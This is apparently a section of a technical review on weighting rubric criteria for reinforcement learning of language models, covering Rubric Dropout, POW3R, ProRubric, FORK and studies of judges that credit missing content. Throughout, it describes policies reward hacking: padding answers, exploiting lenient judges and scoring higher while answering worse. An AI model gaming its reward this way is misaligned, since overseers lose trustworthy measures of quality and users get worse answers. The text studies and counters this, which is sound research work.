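The evidence for the disagreement rule is weaker than it appears from these figures. In a test of different thresholds, the score was 0.314 with no answers ignored, 0.273 with 2% ignored, 0.330 with 5% ignored and 0.301 with 9% ignored. At least part of this irregularity looks like variation between training runs. On science questions, where Liu and colleagues repeated each run five times, the rule scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also point out that the rule may discard answers in which only one judge noticed a danger.

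*EvoLM* (2026) reports that a policy trained with a single judge scored 69.3%, while policies trained with several ways of combining five judges scored between 66.2% and 67.7%. But the single judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was also used for the evaluation, which probably favoured the policy trained with that judge alone.

### How Rubric Dropout works

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) creates many weightings without new rubrics. At every training step, it removes a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge still scores the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

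All 16 answers to a prompt share the same random selection, called a *mask*. With separate masks, two identical answers could get different rewards if one mask dropped mostly criteria they passed and the other mostly criteria they failed. A shared mask also means the reward needs no rescaling for missing criteria, because GRPO cancels any scaling factor common to the whole group.

To see what dropout does to the reward, let δₖ be an answer's result on criterion k minus the group's average result, and let bₖ be 1 if the mask keeps the criterion and 0 if not. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage over its group is

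u = b₁w₁δ₁ + … + bₙwₙδₙ

If the mask drops each criterion independently with probability f, then bₖ has mean 1 − f and variance f(1 − f). Means and variances of independent terms add, so

mean of u = (1 − f)(w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ)

variance of u = f(1 − f)(w₁²δ₁² + … + wₙ²δₙ²)

The mean is the full rubric's result multiplied by a constant, as the averaging identity would suggest. Dropout therefore adds noise without correcting or hedging the nominal weights. The amount of noise depends on how an answer's advantage is spread across the criteria. Suppose all weights are 1 and f is 0.5. One answer is 0.8 above its group's average on a single criterion, and another is 0.1 above average on each of eight criteria. Both have a mean advantage of 0.4, but the first gets no credit for its only strength in half of the steps, so its standard deviation is 0.4, compared with 0.14 for the second.

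Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. They call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism, partly because the formulas describe the advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That division can matter when, for example, answer X passes one criterion worth 3 points and answer Y passes two others worth 1 point each. X always wins under the full rubric. Among the eight possible masks (ignoring the rule about keeping three criteria), X wins under four, Y wins under three, and they tie under one. With only two answers in the group, GRPO gives the winner the same advantage whatever the margin, so dropout works like a vote among smaller rubrics and reduces the influence of the heavily weighted criterion.

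### Rubric Dropout experiments

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics that averaged almost 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each model's answers on held-out prompts and rubrics. The medical test was the hard subset of HealthBench, and the science test was 368 questions from ResearchQA.

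Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The science policy fell by about 22 points from its peak. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain and model | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
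| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. At 8B, a 50% dropout rate also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge passed but the stronger judge failed, from 40.4% to 37.2% on medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% on science. Scores on the full training rubrics hardly changed. Among types of criteria, two of the largest gains were in using the context of a medical question and in making scientific comparisons, where a fixed template is unlikely to help.

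Dropout helps mostly by slowing the decline. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that dropout preserved late in training. A designer who can get occasional checks from a stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak, with or without dropout. Dropout is more useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. It still helped when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data.

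Yang and colleagues also trained the 8B medical model at other dropout rates. Its late scores were 28.7 at 20%, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%, compared with 28.2 without dropout. They recommend 30–50% and suggest that at 60% too few criteria remain to cover what matters.

These differences are hard to interpret because almost every condition had only one training run. The exception was the 4B medical model at 50%, which had two runs that averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The table above uses the first, which beats the run without dropout by 3 points, while the second scored just below the run without dropout. The 3.1-point gap between these two runs with the same settings is larger than every medical gain in the table and every difference in the test of dropout rates. The 8B science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points are harder to attribute to chance, and the consistent direction of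 the results supports them.

Why dropout helped on science is also unclear. By the end of training, every answer from the science policy without dropout had reached the length limit, so truncation could explain part of its decline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge is not ground truth and that they tested only one model family and one training algorithm.

### Dropping similar criteria together

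Random dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in only 12.5% of steps. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, which removes the repeated reward in 50% of steps. For example, one block in a medical rubric about a children's elbow injury contains four criteria about the joint's anatomy, including one that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

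The same arithmetic explains why a designer who tests a rubric by removing one criterion at a time can miss duplicates. If a criterion appears three times, removing one copy leaves two in place, so the ranking may barely change and each copy looks unimportant. Removing all three together shows their combined effect on the ranking.

Yang and colleagues group criteria into blocks by how similar their wording is. They report that, at a 50% dropout rate, block dropout raised the stronger judge's late score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, across both domains and all three model sizes. The largest gain, on the 4B medical model, again depends on which runs they compare. Block dropout scored 25.9 against 23.1 for ordinary dropout in the later runs, but 25.1 against 26.2 in the earlier ones. The other five comparisons each have one run per method, and all favour block dropout.

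Dropping criteria in blocks is also risky. If a rubric has four safety criteria because safety matters most, dropping them together leaves some training steps with no reward for safety. Yang and colleagues mention setting the dropout rate to zero for criteria that must always count, but did not test this. A designer could instead remove the repetition before training. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends deleting redundant criteria and choosing weights that keep correlated criteria from counting too much.

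### Reweighting with POW3R

Dropout treats all criteria alike, whereas POW3R gives extra weight to those that currently distinguish a policy's answers. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that in about half of cases, a new policy's answers to a prompt either all passed a criterion or all failed it. Such a criterion has effectively no influence on that training step.

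For each criterion, POW3R divides the standard deviation of the results within the group of answers by the average standard deviation for criteria in the same category. It then averages this ratio with 1 and limits the result to between 0.67 and 1.5 to get a multiplier for the criterion's weight. If two equally weighted criteria have pass rates of 50% and 100%, their multipliers are about 1.48 and 0.67, and the first criterion's share of the weight rises from 50% to 69%. POW3R introduces the changes gradually and keeps each category's total weight fixed.

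Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons. On hard HealthBench questions, it scored 1.6 to 3.1 points higher than an ordinary weighted sum for three models, with three runs per result. Giving every category equal weight accounted for 0.8 to 1.7 points of that gain, and the reweighting accounted for the rest.

In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, POW3R did worse than leaving the weights alone. Its late medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, and the training judge wrongly credited 42.2% of criteria, compared with 40.4%. The two methods' best checkpoints scored almost the same, at 31.0 and 31.2, so the difference again appeared during the decline. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R may put the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

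This was not quite the original method, because the medical rubrics had no categories for POW3R to balance and the program applied each change immediately instead of gradually. Without categories, taking weight away from criteria that every answer passes has no effect, because GRPO's rescaling cancels it. The only remaining effect is to shift weight among the criteria that do distinguish answers, towards those with pass rates near 50%. The comparison also rests on one run of each method, and the 1.2-point difference between them is much smaller than the gap between the two identical 4B runs.

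In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, by contrast, POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average. The studies may be measuring different things, since Tyagi and colleagues tested on new prompts with a judge from the same family as the training judge, while *Rubric Dropout* used a judge from another family and looked at late training. POW3R also needed only a quarter to two fifths of the usual number of steps to reach a given score. If it helps the policy learn tricks faster as well as real improvements, comparing methods at a fixed late step would put it at a disadvantage. The same concern applies to the reweighting in *MetaRubric*. A designer using either method should therefore have a judge from another model family check the policy throughout training, and keep the checkpoint that judge scores highest.

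## Errors that every weighting shares

Testing or hedging the weights leaves the list of criteria and the judge's scores unchanged, and most methods also keep the weighted sum. If any of these is wrong, a candidate can win under every plausible weighting and still be bad.

### What the guarantee covers

Robustness over a plausible set W gives two guarantees if some weight vector v in W makes v·s(y) the true value of every candidate y, where s(y) is the measured score vector. Even if v is unknown, the chosen candidate's true value is at least its worst-case score, and it falls short of the best available candidate by at most its largest regret. For A in the running example, the worst-case score is 60 and the largest regret is 10.

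If no such v exists, pick any v in W and write the true value as v·s(y) + e(y), where e(y) is whatever the weighted sum gets wrong. Choosing y when x was available then loses

v·(s(x) − s(y)) + e(x) − e(y)

The first term is still at most y's largest regret, but the plausible set doesn't limit the difference between the errors. A designer who knows that every error lies between −ε and ε can cap the loss at the largest regret plus 2ε, but must get that error bound from a source other than the weights. A long search also makes large errors more likely, as "Ensembles of rubrics" explains.

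One cause of error is a missing criterion. Suppose candidate F scores 95 for accuracy and 70 for clarity but is dangerous to follow. Its safety score would be 0, compared with 90 for C, and safety deserves half of the weight. For accuracy weights from 0.4 to 0.8, the totals are:

Without safety: F = 70 + 25w, or 80 to 90, and C = 62

With safety: F = ½(70 + 25w) + ½ × 0, or 40 to 45, and C = ½ × 62 + ½ × 90 = 76

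The judge may also measure a criterion wrongly. Suppose it gives candidate G 90 for accuracy and 75 for clarity, but a careful check would give G only 30 for accuracy:

Measured: G = 75 + 15w, or 81 to 87, and C = 62

Correct: G = 75 − 45w, or 57 to 39, and C = 62

Finally, the criteria and scores may be right but the rule for combining them wrong. Suppose an essential item is worth 1 point and each optional item between 0.25 and 0.5. Answer H fails the essential item but passes five optional items that its rival fails, and the rival passes the essential one. If failing the essential item makes an answer useless, then:

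H's lead under the weighted sum: at least 5 × 0.25 − 1 = 0.25 points

H's true value: 0

Widening the set of plausible weights can help only by applying the wrong rule. Over the full simplex, H's worst-case score is zero, but so is the worst-case score of any answer that fails even one optional item.

### The theory of omitted criteria

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the machine's search converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

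Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement, the optimum is about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others. The true value is then about 14.1, while an even split across all four would give 20.

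The first theorem applies to any continuous objective that rises whenever a measured attribute rises. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition. The worst-case score over a closed set of plausible weightings also meets it if every weight is positive, because raising any score then raises the total under every weighting. Maximin therefore does not protect a criterion that the rubric omits.

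The loss can be much larger than in the example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a necessary and sufficient condition under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, provided that an attribute the objective omits can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The proviso matters for rubrics because there is a limit to how dull an essay can be, while a medical answer that omits a warning can do a great deal of harm.

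The theorems assume that the search runs to completion and that the omitted quality competes with the measured ones. In the recommendation example, the true value rises at first and later falls. A short search may therefore do no damage, but a search that looks safe after 50 rounds may do damage if it continues to 500.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine can hold constant the attributes that the objective leaves out, or the person can revise the objective regularly. They show that revision guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources, moves slowly enough between revisions, and works on the attributes that currently bring the most value per resource used. A rubric designer could similarly pause a search at intervals, look for qualities that have got worse, and add them as criteria.

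Adding criteria can also cause problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies objectives that reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward M but commits the agent to a long time in an ordinary state. If the objective gives M/20 for staying at the intermediate step, the agent gets a higher average reward by never moving on. A rubric that rewards citing sources when the goal is true claims could have the same problem.

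### Judges that credit missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated measurement errors from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three frontier models then scored the same answers with the same rubrics and weights, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's had to come from their verdicts on individual criteria.

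Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science.

The policy trained with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The other policy was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between judges in their *Rubric Dropout* experiments (see "Ensembles of rubrics").

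Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted related content that did not meet the criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. The experiment had only one training run per setting, and the panel may make some of the same errors.

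*MetaRubric* tests directly whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. It starts with 1,000 responses that the judge had marked as correct on a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 edited each response in two ways, removing everything needed to satisfy the criterion in one version and only generic statements in the other. The table shows how often two judges still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
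|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content removed only 11 percentage points more credit than deleting irrelevant text. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content behind, so some of the remaining credit may be deserved, but probably not most of it.

Undeserved credit can make training reinforce an answer it would otherwise discourage. Suppose three answers to a prompt score 0.5 each and a fourth scores 0.6, including 0.2 of undeserved credit. The fourth is 0.075 above the group's average, so training makes answers like it more likely. Without that credit, it would be 0.075 below average.

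*MetaRubric* also gives an example in which no weight would help. A criterion requires the answer to ask for the patient's location, but if its wording is loose, the judge credits an answer that merely mentions regional differences. A higher weight would only increase the credit for this error. The proposed method scores whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, then takes the lowest of these scores. It also rewrites unclear criteria. After training with this method, accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than after training with a fixed judge. The method also changes several other things, including the weights, so these gains don't show how much the stricter scoring contributed.

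Another approach is to rely on a language model's judgement only where necessary. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses exact, programmed checks for criteria that allow them. For each remaining criterion, it shows the language model judge only the material needed to assess it.

### When the rubric itself prefers worse answers

Even accurate verdicts on a rubric's criteria won't reveal a decline in qualities the rubric omits. In a second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to choose between answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance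 by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics appear to reward including things much more than avoiding things. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that require some content to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that forbid something carried 8.6%. Training raised the satisfaction rate for the first kind from 27.6% to 42.5% but lowered it for the second from 51.6% to 49.6%.

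Given the gain of 14.9 points and the loss of 2.0, the rubric's preference would reverse only if the second kind of criterion had more than about 88% of the weight. Few designers would include such a weighting in a plausible set, and the rubric would then mostly reward answers for saying little. The large loss in quality barely affected scores on the existing criteria, which suggests missing criteria more than wrong weights. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and that they didn't test other weights.

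### Easy criteria that offset essential ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines the rule for combining criteria. A weighted sum rewards each criterion according to its weight, regardless of how hard it is to satisfy. If a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink water have equal weights, the policy can gain as much from the reminder, which it can already write reliably, as from the decision. Gains on easy criteria can therefore hide a failure on an essential one, an effect called *compensation*.

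ProRubric groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it. Suppose two criteria each carry 10% of the weight, and the policy satisfies the hard one 20% of the time and the easy one 50% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, always satisfying the easy one would raise the expected reward by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the two form a group with 20% of the weight, the same change raises it by only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. Once the easy criterion always holds, improving the hard one raises the expected reward twice as much as it would under the sum.

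The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, with three runs per method. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, which training didn't use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
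| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The reweighting was meant to fix the rubric. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting items and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria's share of the positive weight rose from 13.5% to about 38%. Appropriateness still fell as much as it had under the original weights. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss.

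This is good evidence that a large but ordinary change of weights may not be enough, but it doesn't rule out more extreme reweighting. If one essential yes-or-no criterion outweighs all the others together, nothing can offset a failure on it, and the experiment didn't test such weights.

The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the combining rule. In the grouped version, the judge gives one verdict per group instead of one per criterion, which may change how it assesses the answer. A single overall rating, which doesn't require every criterion to hold, did at least as well as grouping, so part of the improvement may come from better judgement of the answer as a whole. Grouping the existing criteria also helped much less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

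In edits to the untrained model's answers on 300 medical cases, mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and paraphrasing changed it by about 1. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for padding, and the extra item then lowered the reward by 0.3. But grouping did not make the key recommendation count for more, since deleting it still lowered the reward by only 0.8.

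ProRubric also adds a *failure clause* to each group, which describes something that makes the answer fail regardless of what else it contains. With these clauses and the rewritten criteria, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 2.2 points, and recommending a needless risky test lowered it by 5.8. No criterion in the original rubrics forbade such a test, so this part of the method corrects an omission. The trained model's appropriateness score still stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric still adds the groups together, so extra material can earn a reward.

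### A precision objective

*Eat Your Precision* compares higher weights on existing criteria with a new measurement. One of its comparison methods uses the prompt described in "How designers set weights today", which raises the weight of items about things to avoid. The paper's own method, FORK, adds a measure of *precision*, which is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. It combines precision P with rubric coverage R using the harmonic mean:

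2PR / (P + R)

An answer with 90% coverage and 10% precision has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%, so high coverage can't make up for very low precision under the harmonic mean. A variant of the harmonic mean gives coverage more influence.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, as percentages. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained model's.

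| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| Higher weights on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 |
| Two extra criteria, for necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 |

On HealthBench, the higher weights gave a win rate of 6.3%, slightly below the weighted sum's 7.1%, while FORK reached 74.1%. This result fits the finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that changing the weights of existing criteria does little. Adding the missing qualities as two more yes-or-no criteria didn't help much either. A single verdict on whether every sentence is necessary gives a policy little reward for removing one bad sentence from a long answer, and many other criteria can easily outweigh the verdict.

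The papers conflict on how much the combining rule matters. When FORK used the ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean, precision was slightly higher, at 55.3%, and coverage fell to 26.2%. The average of two scores is a weighted sum, so most of the gain in precision came from measuring each sentence and did not require a different rule. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by contrast, grouping recovered much of what ProRubric did on medicine without new criteria. The experiments used different models and tests, and the precision paper doesn't give a win rate for the ordinary average, so they don't show which repair matters more in general.

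FORK can also make a rubric's omissions worse. It counts a sentence as necessary only if it matches one of the rubric's criteria, so a useful warning that no criterion mentions lowers the reward. This caused no obvious problem in the medical test, where GPT-5.4 rated FORK's answers as safer than the weighted-sum policy's, but it could with a rubric that has larger gaps.

### Telling a weight problem from the other faults

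A designer can start with the pairwise choices described in "Making the final pick" if the readers haven't seen the rubric. In the running example, different choices point to different faults.

| Readers prefer | Accuracy weights that fit | Possible faults |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0.5 or less | Wrong nominal weights, or any of the other faults |
| C to both A and B | None | Wrong rule, measurement error or missing criterion |
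| D to C | None | Measurement error or missing criterion |

C scores higher than D on both criteria, so any rule that rewards higher scores puts C first. If readers consistently prefer D, no such rule can explain their preference. With many criteria, some weights will fit a small number of comparisons by chance, so the designer should fit the weights to some of the comparisons and test them on the rest.

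The next step is to have people or an independent judge re-score the same candidates on the same criteria, because wrong scores can look like any of the other faults. If the new scores explain the readers' choices, the original judge was at fault. Deleting the required content from some answers, as in *MetaRubric*, shows which criteria the judge credits too easily. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies with deliberately biased judges. A designer could also bias a judge on purpose to test whether these checks catch a known error.

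If the scores hold up, the designer should ask the readers for their reasons. A reason that no criterion covers can become a new criterion, and if the readers' choices then fit the rubric, the rubric was missing that criterion. If the readers give no new reasons, the most likely remaining fault is the rule for combining verdicts. The designer should test that rule by having a program combine the same verdicts in two ways, as a weighted sum and with credit only for complete groups. Keeping the verdicts fixed avoids the ambiguity in the ProRubric comparison.

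Language models are a risky substitute for human readers at this stage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models compared science answers without a rubric. Among the pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 90.3% of the time.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that can help decide when to run these checks during training. It takes little compute and doesn't need a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference normally shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising. But the signal only measures how well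 the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal criteria missing from it.
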